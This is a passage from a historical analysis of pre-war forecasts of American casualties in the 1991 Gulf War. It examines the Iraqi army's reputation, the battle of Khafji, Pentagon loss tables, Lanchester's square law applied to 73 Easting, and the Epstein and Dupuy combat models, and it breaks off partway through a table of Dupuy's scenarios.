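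A low opinion of the Iraqi army was consistent with expecting it to inflict heavy casualties. Most of the criticisms concerned attacking, manoeuvring and responding to surprise, which an army in trenches does little of. The Iraqis had practised holding fortified ground longer than anything else, and the coalition would have to attack them there to free Kuwait. Carus listed the army's weaknesses but still thought that fortifications would limit the damage from bombing, and that a ground offensive could be "extremely expensive" unless the troops' morale had been totally shattered.

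### The battle of Khafji

The coalition saw the Iraqi army fight more than three weeks before the ground offensive. On 29 January 1991, twelve days into the bombing, Iraq committed four divisions to an operation on the Saudi border. *Iraqi Perspectives Project Phase II Um Al-Ma'arik (The Mother of All Battles)* (Woods, 2008) reconstructs the operation from captured Iraqi records. Two armoured divisions were to draw off coalition aircraft with feints. One mechanised division was to sweep through the Saudi desert and return to Kuwait, while another, the 5th, seized the evacuated town of Khafji. Saddam wanted a ground battle while his army was still strong. He briefed the commanders himself and told them that this enemy lacked the determination of the Iranians.

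At the start of the attack, Iraqi forces showed some of the skill that Iraq's admirers had described. The 5th Division's corps lost only two tanks while moving up to the border, hiding its vehicles among buildings on the coast and under smoke from burning oil wells. Its troops crossed after dark, met little resistance and held the town by about one in the morning. The attack surprised the coalition's commanders.

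The feints went less well. One brigade of the 3rd Armoured Division lost nearly everything near the al-Wafra oilfield, and an Iraqi officer said afterwards that only its name was left.

The commander of the 5th Division wanted to leave Khafji before daylight, because his men had brought few supplies and he did not think they could defend a town under air attack. His corps commander told him to stay. The division held on through 30 January, but early the next morning aircraft destroyed one of its regiments and coalition troops came in through the gap. The divisional commander recalled his soldiers telling him that they could deal with the enemy on the ground if he protected them from the air, which he had no means of doing. The division withdrew that evening.

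Before ordering the retreat, the corps commander asked Baghdad for permission, although the high command had left the decision to him a day and a half earlier. Woods finds no explanation in the records. One would expect such a request in an army where failure could mean execution, and it supports the critics of Iraqi command more than it supports Pelletiere and Johnson.

The Saudi general whose forces retook the town counted 32 Iraqi dead, 35 wounded and 463 prisoners. An Iraqi report listed higher losses: 66 killed, 137 wounded, 566 missing and 112 armoured vehicles lost, perhaps because it also covered units outside the town. The Saudi count gives about fourteen prisoners for every man killed, and the Iraqi count gives nearly nine missing for every man killed. The figures are small, and troops cut off in a town have few alternatives to surrender. But these men came from a mechanised division,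 one of the better parts of the army, and had been in action for less than two days.

Schwarzkopf compared the importance of Khafji to that of a mosquito on an elephant, but the Pentagon's final report concluded from the battle that aircraft would probably hit any Iraqi unit that moved. This undermined one half of the system that had stopped Iran, because the armoured reserves behind the line had to move to be useful. Khafji did not test the other half, the line itself, because coalition troops had not yet attacked an Iraqi trench line. A forecaster could therefore have accepted all the evidence from the battle and still expected heavy losses in the minefields.

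Iraq's leaders considered Khafji a victory. A military intelligence chief said that Egypt had lost the 1967 war to 150 Israeli aircraft, while a single Iraqi division had endured 360 air raids. Officers reported that morale had soared, and within days Saddam was discussing a second attack on the town, this time with infantry who could fight from inside it.

### What Saddam Hussein expected

Saddam and his ministers had been making their own forecasts since the autumn, and recordings of some of them survive. In November 1990 Taha Ramadan, a senior member of the ruling council, predicted an easier war than the one with Iran because the Americans would be fighting far from home. He thought they could keep fighting for only three years. Izzat al-Duri, another senior member, wanted to fight on until the war tore American society apart as Vietnam had. Tariq Aziz, the foreign minister, believed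 that the Americans would not attack at all if they expected a long battle.

Saddam agreed that Iraq should show the enemy that the war would be long. He also ordered the army to form 35 new divisions, which he later described as a warning to the enemy to stay out. Woods compares this to a pufferfish inflating itself. The expansion may have made sense as a deterrent, but an army that adds so many divisions in a few months has to spread its experienced officers and men more thinly.

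Saddam once told his staff that four Iraqi casualties for every American one would be a great victory. He thought 5,000 American deaths would stop Bush. If deaths followed the same ratio, Iraq would have lost 20,000 people. That loss would have been acceptable by the standard of the war with Iran, in which 105,000 Iraqis died by a conservative estimate.

Saddam Hussein's view that Americans would not tolerate heavy casualties was reasonable, and American commanders worried about the same thing. His mistake was to assume that Iraq could inflict those casualties. Iran had sent its infantry against Iraqi guns year after year, but the coalition did not need to do so until it had bombed those guns for 38 days.

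The Iraqis expected air attacks. In August 1990 their military intelligence warned of the coalition's superiority in the air, and Saddam made surviving air attack the first priority. The army dispersed its units, dug shelters and set out 689 wrecked or captured vehicles as decoys. In December it built a replica of a defensive position in Kuwait, more than two kilometres long, and put animals inside the shelters to see how they fared. Aircraft and artillery then bombarded the replica heavily. The army's chief of staff described the damage as "very low", and commanders from every corps watched a second demonstration on 19 December.

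The test may have given them too much confidence. One key aim was a shelter that could survive a direct hit from a 250-pound bomb, but most of the general-purpose bombs the US Air Force dropped weighed 500 or 750 pounds. The Iraqis underestimated the scale of the attack by even more. On 26 December, military intelligence estimated that American aircraft could fly about 200 combat sorties (flights by a single aircraft) a day. The coalition flew more than 2,700 sorties of all kinds on the first day and averaged about 1,000 strikes a day over the whole war. Woods thinks the analysts probably extrapolated from what Iraq's own air force could do. Saddam said afterwards that he had expected intense bombing, but had not expected it to last a month and a half.

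The shelters still gave much of the protection their builders intended. By the Gulf War Air Power Survey's figures, bombing killed less than 4 per cent of the men in the theatre, while several times as many deserted. The tests had measured damage to positions and physical effects on animals, but they could not show whether soldiers would stay in their shelters for weeks with aircraft overhead and supplies running short.

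Saddam knew that the lessons of the Iranian war had limits. In November he told his commanders to draw on them but not to plan "as if we were at war with Iran". One corps in Kuwait cut its forward positions by almost half and moved troops further back, so that the enemy would not find the main defence where it expected to. But the Iranian war still shaped what Saddam thought was likely. In early January he joked to his generals about the United Nations deadline, comparing it to Iran's promise that 1987 would be the decisive year, which had passed without a decision.

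### Which experience carried over

An assessor in January 1991 could have asked what each Iraqi skill had depended on in the war with Iran, and whether the coalition could take that away. Digging, camouflage and moving troops at night needed little beyond practice, and the Iraqis did them well enough in 1991 to save many lives and to surprise the coalition at Khafji. Rushing armoured reserves to a threatened sector required roads that were safe from aircraft. The offensives of 1988 had relied on rehearsal, abundant shells and chemical weapons. Iraq still had chemical weapons in 1991, including 13,000 artillery shells filled with mustard gas, but did not use them against the coalition. Woods thinks the most plausible reason is that coalition threats of retaliation deterred Saddam.

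The assessor would also have had to ask which soldiers had the experience, because it is spread unevenly within an army and Iraq's weakest soldiers were at the front. The poor state of their units was a reason to expect fewer coalition losses at the border than the Iraqi army's record suggested. It was little help in judging the Republican Guard, which would have to fight a kind of armoured enemy it had never faced.

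The word "battle-hardened" also implies that years of combat make soldiers readier to fight again. Cordesman raised the opposite possibility in the Los Angeles Times in August 1990. He said that most of Saddam's troops had spent their entire adult lives at war, and that as time dragged on they would start to think about what their families had lost in the last one. Iraqis had answered the call-up in the 1980s when Iran was threatening to overrun their country. Their commanders knew that Kuwait was a different cause. On 11 January 1991, six days before the bombing began, the general in charge of one of the corps in Kuwait told his officers to hold more meetings with their men to convince them that Kuwait was Iraqi territory and as worth fighting for as Basra or Baghdad.

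## The US military's casualty forecasts

By the autumn of 1990, American intelligence had reason to think that many Iraqi soldiers would not fight for Kuwait. *Saddam Pulls Back Elite Forces* (Anderson and Van Atta, 1990), a newspaper column published on 5 November, reported that classified Pentagon documents predicted thousands of front-line troops would surrender in the first days of a war. According to the column, this prediction had not led the Pentagon to lower its casualty estimates.

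Most of the official forecasts that reached commanders or the press were for 20,000 American casualties or more, and one of that size was still in use a week before the ground attack. Staff officers used loss-rate tables and computer war games that made little or no allowance for an enemy who might give up.

### The official numbers

The first official figure reached the public in early September 1990. The magazine U.S. News & World Report attributed to the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Council an estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 Americans dead and wounded. The Bush administration declined to comment. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* traces this and three other official estimates, and a chronology on GulfLINK records one more, which the New York Times reported in November:

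| Date | Origin | Forecast of American losses |
|---|---|---|
| Early September 1990 | Joint Chiefs and National Security Council, according to U.S. News & World Report | 20,000–30,000 dead and wounded |
| Early in the crisis | Army Personnel Command | about 40,000 total losses |
| 27 November 1990 | Pentagon, according to the New York Times | several thousand dead and many times that number wounded |
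| December 1990 | Central Command's medical staff, briefing the defense secretary and General Powell | 20,000 casualties, including 7,000 killed |
| Mid-February 1991 | Personnel Command | 20,000 casualties in the first five days |

The highest forecast, the Personnel Command's 40,000, was probably for a different battle. The command, which had to replace lost soldiers, seems to have taken the number from plans made before the crisis for defending Saudi Arabia against an Iraqi invasion. "Total losses" in Army planning could also include soldiers who fell ill or had accidents.

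Forecasts with the same total could also imply very different daily casualty rates. The February estimate works out to 4,000 casualties a day. In *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, Army major Aaron Anderson (2020) cites a run of Central Command's computer war game that gave 30,000 casualties in 20 days, or 1,500 a day.

According to Aaron Anderson, Schwarzkopf expected 5,000 to 10,000 casualties, well below what his medical staff were planning for. His deputy, Lieutenant General Calvin Waller, expected to lose 20 to 40 per cent of his front-line units, the ones that would do the hardest fighting, in a war of just over a week. At that rate, a division of 15,000 would have 3,000 to 6,000 casualties. The War Horse, a news site on military affairs, applies Waller's percentage to all 500,000 American troops instead of just the front-line units, which would mean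 at least 100,000 casualties.

In their column, Jack Anderson and Van Atta treated casualties as deaths. They wrote that the Pentagon's "casualty estimates" showed that tens of thousands of Americans "could die in the first few weeks", and they ended with a figure for how many could die in the first 20 days. A Washington Post clipping about another Anderson column, from 1 November, contains a claim of 30,000 killed. Christopher Lawrence's *Estimating Combat Casualties II* (2016) calls this typical of the discussion at the time.

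The figure of 30,000 and the period of 20 days both match the war-game run, so the columnists had probably seen or heard of a forecast of 30,000 casualties and mistaken casualties for deaths. Another run of the same model gave 10,000 killed and 35,000 wounded, which means 22 per cent of the casualties died. The share was 35 per cent in the medical staff's December briefing. At those rates, 30,000 casualties would include between 6,700 and 10,500 deaths, so the mistake made the predicted number of deaths three or four times as high.

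### How staff officers calculated losses

Third Army, the headquarters that planned the Army's part of the ground war, had several manuals but no single method that tied them together. One was a 1989 textbook from the Army's staff college, which had a table of "historical planning ratios" showing how strong a force should be, relative to its enemy, for each kind of mission. Aaron Anderson points out that the textbook didn't explain what history the ratios came from.

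The best-known ratio of this kind is the three-to-one advantage that attackers are said to need. Stars and Stripes (1990), the American forces' newspaper, discussed this rule in December because the administration seemed ready to attack without such an advantage. It cited an Army report on past battles in which outnumbered attackers had won nearly half the time. It also reported that the Army's computer models predicted an overwhelming victory, so the official methods were right about who would win.

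The rule also has a version for losses, which the Dupuy Institute traces to a 1958 Army manual for running field exercises. The manual assessed casualties "in inverse ratio to combat power", so a force three times as strong as its enemy would lose one soldier for every three the enemy lost. By this rule, the coalition's advantage in numbers on 24 February meant it should have lost one soldier for every two or three Iraqis. Even the lowest estimate of Iraqi deaths gives a ratio of six Iraqis to one coalition soldier.

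A defender of the three-to-one rule could apply it to combat power, which is more than numbers, but someone would then have to put a value on the quality of each army. Lawrence also distinguishes combat power from numbers, and notes that Trevor Dupuy rejected the rule in the Post clipping but went on to discuss ratios of combat power. The Army's 1984 manual for staff work directed commanders to avoid "a detailed study of personnel or weapons on both sides" and to rely on a general impression. It supplied numbers for only two parts of combat power, manoeuvre and fire support.

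For casualties, staff officers could turn to Field Manual 101-10-1/2, a 1987 book of planning data. It contained a table of daily losses as a percentage of a unit's strength. An officer chose the type of operation, found the percentage and multiplied it by the number of soldiers. The rates below are for battle losses in a division in contact with the enemy, and the last column applies them to a division of 15,000, keeping its strength constant:

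| Operation | First day | Each later day | Losses in five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a fortified zone | 6.3% | 3.2% | 2,865 |
| Attack on a position | 3.8% | 1.9% | 1,710 |
| Pursuit | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1,350 |
| Defence of a position | 1.9% | 1.0% | 885 |
| In contact, neither side attacking | 0.7% | 0.7% | 525 |

A division attacking a fortified zone would lose 945 soldiers on the first day and 480 on each of the next four, or 2,865 in all. The Army had seven divisions in the Gulf, which at that rate would lose 20,055 soldiers, almost exactly the Personnel Command's forecast of 20,000 casualties in five days. This calculation is only an illustration, and no surviving worksheet shows that the Personnel Command made it. Reducing each division's strength daily to account for earlier losses would lower the total to about 18,600.

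The result also depends heavily on which row is chosen. Under the final plan, only one of the seven Army divisions, the 1st Infantry, was to break through the fortified line, while most of the others went around it or followed behind. The calculation gives losses of about 11,000 men for one division attacking a fortified zone and six in pursuit.

War games were the other source of casualty forecasts. Central Command held an exercise called Internal Look from 20 to 28 July 1990 to test its plan for defending the Arabian peninsula against Iraq, which invaded Kuwait five days after the exercise ended. The exercise's computer model stayed in use, and Aaron Anderson, drawing on a Washington Post report, writes that Schwarzkopf ran hundreds of war games between August and January. Repeated runs could not correct any wrong assumption that was the same in all of them.

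### Faults in the tables and models

Aaron Anderson found that the manual's loss rates came mainly from the First World War and the Korean War, in which armies spent long periods attacking defenders who held a continuous line. The age of the data was a weakness, perhaps because casualty rates had since fallen. In *Ground Forces Battle Casualty Rate Patterns*, a summary of four years' research for the Pentagon, Kuhn (1992) compared the Second World War with the Arab-Israeli wars and with exercises at the Army's desert training centre. He found no evidence that rates had risen since 1945, and some signs that they had fallen. Many planners had assumed that deadlier weapons must have pushed rates up.

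In Kuhn's data, whether the defence held together mattered more. The two sides lost men at fairly similar rates when the defenders kept an unbroken line. When attackers broke through and overran large parts of the defending army, their own losses fell and the defenders' losses rose sharply, mostly because so many defenders were captured or missing. A planner who expected a breakthrough therefore needed a different set of rates from one who expected a stalemate. The manual's table had a row for pursuit, but an officer who chose the row for a fortified zone had to forecast heavy losses for every later day too.

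The calculation does not take the Iraqi army into account. The officer multiplies his own strength by a percentage, so the result is the same whether he faces the Republican Guard or half a battalion of demoralized reservists. Iraq's supposed rank as the fourth-largest army could have affected the result only indirectly, if it led him to choose a row with a higher casualty rate or to plan for more days of fighting. In its order of 13 January, one of Third Army's two corps listed 41 Iraqi divisions by type and expected most units to be at 75 per cent of their capability, but it did not explain how its planners had reached that figure.

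Applying one rate to a whole army adds a further error. The Army had published casualty tables since 1932, and the Dupuy Institute notes that the early ones came with a warning that large formations lose a smaller share of their men than small ones. In a large formation, some units fight hard while others wait, move or guard a flank. Kuhn found the same mistake in a computer simulation of a war in Europe, in which defenders along a 600-kilometre front lost men for 60 days without a pause, at a rate that assumed the enemy was making its main attack everywhere at once.

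Judged against Kuhn's figures, the February forecast was at or above the highest casualty rate a modern army had suffered in a hard attack. The American divisions had about 150,000 soldiers, so 20,000 casualties in five days would be 27 per 1,000 soldiers per day. Armies attacking an unbroken defence in past campaigns had lost 6 to 12 per 1,000 per day in their worst ten-day periods. The forecast would average 13 over ten days even if nobody were hurt in the next five days. Both forecast rates are slightly too high, because some of the casualties would have been outside the divisions. In the most successful offensives before 1991, attackers had lost about 3 per 1,000 per day, which would be 4,500 casualties in ten days for a force of this size.

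Early plans that assumed a frontal attack explain part of the excess, especially in the September figure, but not most of it. If all seven divisions had faced the Iraqis for five days without attacking, the manual's lowest rate would still have given 3,675 battle losses, six times the American total for the whole war.

Davis and Blumenthal (1991) also criticised the Pentagon's computer models. In *The Base of Sand Problem*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, they argued that the Pentagon was spending heavily on faster computers and better displays while neglecting the accuracy of the models. They drafted the paper in March 1990 and updated it in mid-February 1991, before the ground war began, so the ground war's outcome could not have influenced their argument. The Dupuy Institute wrongly describes their criticism as part of the debate after the victory.

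They complained that analysts did little to collect evidence from real battles, and that simulations calculated attrition in great detail while omitting or obscuring command, tactics and other "soft factors". Detailed models often produced loss rates far above any seen in history. Military organisations might accept a new model because it gave the same answers as the old one, only faster. Officers who trained with such models came to believe that an attack needs a big advantage in numbers, because the models underrated surprise, speed and flank attacks, all of which the coalition was about to use.

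Davis and Blumenthal also charged that in November 1990, when the United States was considering an attack in the Gulf, most analysts were using models built almost exclusively for defensive operations by American and allied forces. They wrote that these analysts could not explain in detail what an offensive would require or how bombers could exploit Iraqi weaknesses. Davis and Blumenthal presumed that the Joint Chiefs and Central Command had done better with their own realistic war games, but admitted that they could only speculate.

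Across past battles, they wrote, the raw ratio of forces bore no relationship to the outcome, a finding that bears on every ranking of armies by size. The data made sense only after an analyst had adjusted each side's strength for terrain, preparation, training and organisation. Some of those values may be unknown until the battle is over, so a model that describes a past war well can still be unreliable for the next one. Adding a term for Iraqi skill, as Trevor Dupuy did in his model, would therefore have helped the Army only if somebody had estimated it correctly in advance. In a study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment that July, Posen, Bader and colleagues (1991) nevertheless concluded that no model could cover everything that decides a battle without explicitly representing the quality of the forces.

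Government Executive's *Pentagon war game simulations grow more complex* (2001) reports that modellers predicted the course of the air campaign accurately, but most of them greatly overestimated American casualties on the ground. Modellers can use physics to work out whether a stealth aircraft will get past a radar, but not whether a conscript will stay in his trench, and the Army's models left out this possibility by having simulated soldiers who never ran away.

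### Whether a high planning figure was prudent

Medical planners have good reason to overestimate casualties, because wounded soldiers die if there are too few beds, while extra beds waste only money and reservists' time. American planners also assumed that Iraq would use chemical weapons, which could have filled hospitals in a day. A planning figure of 20,000 casualties may therefore have been sensible even if the officers who wrote it expected far fewer.

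Some of the evidence fits this defence. Waller was acting commander of Third Army in mid-February, when the Personnel Command forecast 20,000 casualties in five days. He told his staff he expected a quick advance deep into Iraq, and warned them to focus on safety and avoiding friendly fire. According to Mueller, Washington had also set a limit on American casualties equivalent to three companies for each coalition brigade, or about 9,000 in all. Officials who approved the attack under that limit can't have regarded 20,000 as the most likely result.

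The defence is weaker when the forecasts are judged as a guide to where hospital beds would be needed. Kuhn found that NATO's plans for Europe overstated losses for whole armies by a factor of two to four but understated them for the corps and divisions at the centre of the fighting. On its worst day, a single division there could lose men at 5 to 15 times the average rate for its corps. Plans of this kind would provide too many beds across the theatre and too few behind the division that needed them.

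A high forecast is also cautious only for some decisions. Overestimating is the safer mistake for a surgeon counting beds, but it can lead a president to decide against a war that would have caused far fewer casualties than forecast, or a commander to move slowly when speed would save lives. Kuhn observed that before the Gulf crisis, casualty estimation had been an obscure technical task, done mainly to work out what resources the services would need. In 1990 people used the same numbers to argue about whether to go to war at all. When the numbers reached the newspapers, they came without a best guess or a statement of how likely they were.

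The Pentagon could have known that its rates were too high. Its officials had commissioned Kuhn's research in 1987, partly because they suspected that existing estimates were too low. Kuhn reported on the historical evidence and on then-current projections before Iraq invaded Kuwait. The Dupuy Institute has since complained that the Pentagon made only a modest effort after 1991 to understand casualties better, and that the Army still had no approved method for estimating them.

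### What the forecasts changed

In September 1990, Central Command's planners began planning an offensive that would use the forces then in the theatre, one Army corps and a Marine force. The air campaign's goal of halving Iraqi strength dates from that month, when they assumed that the ratio of forces would otherwise be unacceptable. The goal thus came partly from the same reasoning as the casualty forecasts.

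When Schwarzkopf's staff presented the one-corps plan to President Bush and his advisers on 11 October, officials objected that it attacked the enemy where it was strong. Schwarzkopf agreed that the plan was weak, and his chief of staff told them that Central Command did not recommend it. The November reinforcements allowed Central Command to plan for two Army corps and the left hook. The Dupuy Institute attributes the change in part to concern about casualties, but there were other reasons. Schwarzkopf had told Bush within days of the invasion that he would need a larger force to expel Iraq from Kuwait, and he could not have sent forces so far west without more troops and fuel trucks.

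Aaron Anderson found that the Army Reserve used the published casualty estimates to prepare 10,000 hospital beds and called up all or part of each of its 24 hospitals meant to augment the regular ones. In the war, 467 US troops were wounded in action. Anderson argues that some of the space and money could have gone to combat units. He also counts cancelled contracts as a cost of overestimation, $111 million for the Army and $212 million for Navy fuel. The fuel contracts are poor evidence about casualty forecasts, because a short war would have left unused fuel regardless of the number of casualties.

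Opponents of the war in Congress took their most alarming material from the forecasts. A column by Representative Ronald Dellums, reported in The Texas Observer (1991), cited an estimate prepared under contract for the Pentagon that the first fourteen weeks of a war might kill more Americans than the 47,356 who had died in battle in Vietnam. On 6 December, Senator Edward Kennedy spoke of at least 2,000 American casualties a week. The Personnel Command later expected as many casualties in five days as that rate would produce in ten weeks.

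Kennedy also told a reporter about 45,000 body bags. Aaron Anderson writes that 16,000 were ordered, which had the manufacturer working around the clock. A quartermaster orders body bags from a planning figure, so they were not independent evidence for the forecast, though people cited them as proof of what the Pentagon really expected.

The House Armed Services Committee began hearings on sanctions, diplomacy and war on 4 December 1990. *The Military Option* (Aspin, 1991), its chairman's report on the likely conduct and consequences of a war, reached members on 8 January 1991, four days before Congress authorised the use of force. The casualty forecasts had helped make the likely losses a central question in the debate, but a majority still voted for war.

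A casualty forecast can turn out wrong because it led planners to change the plan. The September estimate was very likely for a frontal attack by a single corps, which the coalition never made. The coalition's low losses in February 1991 therefore don't show whether the estimate was accurate for that plan. Judging it requires working out how many soldiers the coalition would have lost under the September plan.

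That excuse doesn't apply to the later forecasts. The medical staff gave their figure of 20,000 in December, after Bush had approved the second corps and the flanking plan. The Personnel Command repeated the total in February, after a month of bombing, when Iraqi soldiers were deserting in large numbers. The official forecast had hardly changed since September, even though the plan, the size of the American force and the state of the Iraqi army were all different by then.

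The closest thing to a test of the frontal attack was the Marine assault in Kuwait, where two divisions went directly through the Iraqi fortifications. By the manual's rates, two divisions of 15,000 would have lost about 5,700 men in five days. The Marine Corps had 116 killed and wounded in action in the entire war. The Marines attacked after 38 days of bombing, which planners had demanded partly because they feared heavy losses, so their casualty count doesn't prove that a frontal attack in the autumn would have caused few losses. It does show that Iraq's trenches and minefields were not enough to cause the losses in the table.

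Expectations of heavy fighting lasted into the ground war. Third Army's operations officer expected the campaign to last three to four weeks, with pauses to regroup between battles. According to Government Executive, some American units advanced too cautiously because every enemy in their training simulations had fought to the death.

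## Forecasts from combat models and historical data

Analysts outside the Pentagon published their own forecasts in the last few months before the war. Unlike the Army's loss tables, most of their methods took the Iraqi army into account. Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution scored its weapons, Trevor Dupuy also estimated how well it fought, and Barry Posen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology looked at armies' losses in earlier wars. All three expected the coalition to win, but they predicted far more American casualties in a ground war than the actual 615.

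### Weapon scores

A weapon score combines different weapons into a single number. Robert Toth explained the American system in a December 1990 Los Angeles Times story, excerpted for an online discussion group in *Computer Models Leave U.S. Leaders Sure of Victory* (Jacky, 1990). The Army's war-gaming agency first rated the effectiveness of ten types of weapon. A rifle scored 1.0 and a machine gun 1.77, while a 155-millimetre howitzer scored 1.02 and a rocket launcher 1.16. The howitzer scored barely more than the rifle because each rating was relative only to weapons of the same type. A team of experienced commanders therefore weighted each type, with attack helicopters at the top, then artillery and tanks, and small arms at the bottom.

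To score a unit, an analyst multiplies the number of each weapon by its effectiveness and its weighting, then adds up the results. An American armoured division scored about 130,000 points, which analysts called one armoured division equivalent. An American infantry division scored half as much.

Epstein and his associate Alf Hutter calculated that the coalition would have 17.6 of these equivalents by February. They gave Iraq 17.0, with 7.4 in Kuwait and 9.6 in the area around the border with Iraq. The two sides were almost equal, much as they were in counts of soldiers that assumed Iraqi units were at full strength. But Epstein and Hutter thought Iraq had spread its forces so widely that only 2.3 equivalents would face the main attack. Posen expected the coalition to have a five-to-one advantage where it attacked.

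The system gives a tank the same score regardless of its crew's training or morale, and even if it has no crew. Posen told Toth that such models understated the American advantage because they left out training, supply and command. The weights also came from commanders' opinions, so the final number was less objective than its precision suggests.

### Lanchester's square law

Scores measure the strength of two forces, but an analyst needs a further step to work out how much each will lose. The best-known method comes from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who published it in 1914. Suppose that one side has A vehicles, the other has B vehicles, and every vehicle can fire at any enemy vehicle. Each vehicle on the first side destroys *a* enemy vehicles a minute, and each vehicle on the second side destroys *b*. The two forces then shrink at these rates:

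dA/dt = −*b*B

dB/dt = −*a*A

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves *a*A dA = *b*B dB. If the forces start with A₀ and B₀ vehicles, integrating gives the square law:

*a*(A₀² − A²) = *b*(B₀² − B²)

The first side wins a fight to the finish if *a*A₀² is larger than *b*B₀². Numbers are squared because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more targets. A force with half as many vehicles as its enemy therefore needs vehicles four times as effective to match it. Adding up weapon scores would suggest that twice as effective is enough.

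Squaring the numbers also magnifies any mistake in counting them, so the overcount of Iraqi troops could badly distort a forecast. Dupuy's team thought that 480,000 Iraqis faced 435,000 coalition troops. If the soldiers were equally good, the square law would give Iraq an advantage of 22 per cent. Later counts put about 540,000 coalition ground troops against 200,000 to 220,000 Iraqis, which would give the coalition an advantage of six or seven to one. These ratios are only illustrations, because whole armies never fight all at once.

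### The square law and the battle of 73 Easting

On 26 February, three troops of an American armoured cavalry regiment attacked a Republican Guard brigade near a map line called 73 Easting. Orlansky and Thorpe wrote in *73 Easting*, the proceedings of a conference held that August, that no earlier battle had been recorded in greater detail. By Biddle's figures, the Americans had 68 armoured vehicles, lost one to Iraqi fire and destroyed 113 Iraqi vehicles.

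These numbers make it possible to work the square law backwards. If the Iraqi force fell from 113 vehicles to none and the American force from 68 to 67, the advantage of each American vehicle over each Iraqi one was:

*a*/*b* = 113² ÷ (68² − 67²) = 12,769 ÷ 135 ≈ 95

The calculation treats tanks and troop carriers as identical and leaves out infantry, artillery and aircraft. It also assumes that both sides fired at a constant rate until the last Iraqi vehicle was gone. The result is very sensitive to the number of American losses. Including a second American vehicle, apparently lost to friendly fire, halves the advantage to 48. A military account, *Battle of 73 Easting*, lists only 56 Iraqi vehicles lost, based on a survey that did not cover the whole area, which would reduce the advantage to 23.

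A more serious problem is the assumption that all 113 Iraqi vehicles fought at once. The Americans actually met them in several stages, and many Iraqi crews were in shelters when the firing began. If the Americans had fought ten equal groups of Iraqi vehicles one after another, an advantage of only 9.5 would have produced the same losses. Much of the advantage of 95 may therefore reflect how few Iraqi vehicles could fire back at any moment.

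Biddle also describes a computer simulation of the battle in which the Iraqis had dug their tanks in properly and received warning of the attack. With the same weapons, the Americans lost almost 50 vehicles and the Iraqis about 30. If the simulated brigade had 113 vehicles, the same formula gives an American advantage of about 1.4 to 1. The simulation favored the Iraqis by giving their crews American standards of gunnery, and Government Executive notes that soldiers in Janus, the program Biddle used, are braver than real ones. Even so, such a large drop means that the 95 to 1 advantage can't be a fixed property of the vehicles.

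Forecasters have to use the law in the other direction, by choosing an advantage and calculating the losses from it. For 68 American vehicles fighting 113 Iraqi ones to the finish, the law gives these results:

| Assumed advantage of each American vehicle | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| 1 | all 68 |
| 3 | 49 |
| 6 | 18 |
| 20 | 5 |
| 95 | 1 |

In the model, the Americans win at any advantage above 2.8, so a forecaster with only a rough idea of the right value could have picked the winner but been wrong about American losses by a factor of ten or more. Probably no evidence available in 1990 would have led anyone to choose an advantage of 95.

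### Epstein's Adaptive Dynamic Model

Lanchester's equations assume that two forces go on fighting in the same way however badly the battle goes. Epstein built his Adaptive Dynamic Model to allow for commanders who react to their losses. The analyst sets in advance the rate of loss that each side will tolerate. Defenders whose losses exceed that rate withdraw, giving up ground to reduce their losses, and attackers whose losses exceed it slow down.

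In December 1990 Epstein predicted an 18-day war, with six days of bombing, six of breaking through the Iraqi lines and moving north, and six of mopping up. Toth reported that Epstein expected about 15,000 casualties, a quarter of them dead, with a possible range of 3,600 to 22,000 casualties. The Dupuy Institute reports his forecast that month as 15 to 21 days, 3,000 to 16,000 casualties, and 1,049 to 4,136 killed. The two versions may come from different runs of the model. The actual number of casualties was far below both ranges, and the 148 Americans killed in action were about a seventh of his lowest figure for deaths.

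Part of the error came from the timetable. Epstein expected the ground fighting to last twice as long as the bombing, but the coalition bombed for about nine times as long as it fought on the ground. The forecast allowed for only six days of bombing, so it could not include the desertions that emptied the Iraqi lines over the next month.

The model's treatment of withdrawal also matched events poorly. A defender who withdraws to limit his losses still has an army and can fight again further back, but many Iraqi conscripts surrendered at the first opportunity, and their divisions did not fight again.

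### How Dupuy's model worked

Dupuy, a retired Army colonel, had long argued that the Pentagon's models predicted far too many casualties. In a book published on 1 December 1990, he reported that some analysts familiar with the official models thought his own loss rates for Kuwait were too low. He added that a war might soon show who was right.

His model calculates the combat power of each side by multiplying three quantities:

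combat power = force strength × circumstances × combat effectiveness value

Force strength is the total of a side's weapon scores, adjusted for conditions like terrain and weather. Circumstances include whether the side is attacking or defending, how well it has fortified its position, and whether the enemy has surprised it. The combat effectiveness value is a multiplier for how well one army fights relative to another, meant to account for leadership, training, morale and other qualities not reflected in the weapon scores.

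Dupuy estimated effectiveness from past battles by comparing each battle's actual result with the result he calculated from the weapons and circumstances. He attributed the difference to the quality of the two armies. According to Aaron Anderson, the result had three parts: whether each side achieved its mission, how many casualties it inflicted relative to those it suffered, and how far it advanced. The main database behind the model covered 752 engagements between forces of about division size.

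This method puts a number on quality, but any other mistake in the model also affects that number. If the weapon scores underrate a tank, for example, the army that uses it will seem to have better soldiers. In 1990, American and Iraqi forces had never fought each other, so Dupuy had to infer a value from Iraq's military record since 1941 and from the Arab-Israeli wars.

In *Accuracy of Pre-Kuwait War Forecasts*, a review written less than three weeks after the ceasefire, Dupuy (1991) says he had judged American forces to be about twice as effective as Iraqi ones. He thought unopposed air power would triple this advantage, based partly on what Israeli aircraft had done to Arab troops in 1967. Together, these two factors multiplied the coalition's numerical strength by six, giving it an advantage of 5.4 to one by his team's counts of the two forces. Applying the same factors to the later troop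 counts gives about 15 or 16 to one.

Dupuy forecast casualties by combining the model with loss rates from historical battles. Each army's effectiveness matters at this stage too. The Dupuy Institute notes that better armies inflict losses at a higher rate, as German forces did against Soviet ones in the Second World War and Israeli forces did against Arab ones in 1973.

### Dupuy's five scenarios

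Dupuy published his main forecasts in a book on 13 January 1991, four days before the bombing began. The Dupuy Institute's *Forecasting the 1990-1991 Gulf War* sets out the five scenarios:

| Scenario | Plan | Days | Americans killed | Total American casualties | Range with margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado Springs | Bombing alone | 10–40 | 190–315 | 380–630 | not given |
| Bulldozer | Frontal attack on Kuwait | 10–20 | 1,858–2,068 | 10,190–11,290 | 5,335–16,645 |
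| Leavenworth | Armoured sweep in the west, Marine landing in the east | 10–20 | 1,454–1,664 | 7,763–8,863 | 4,122–12,995 |
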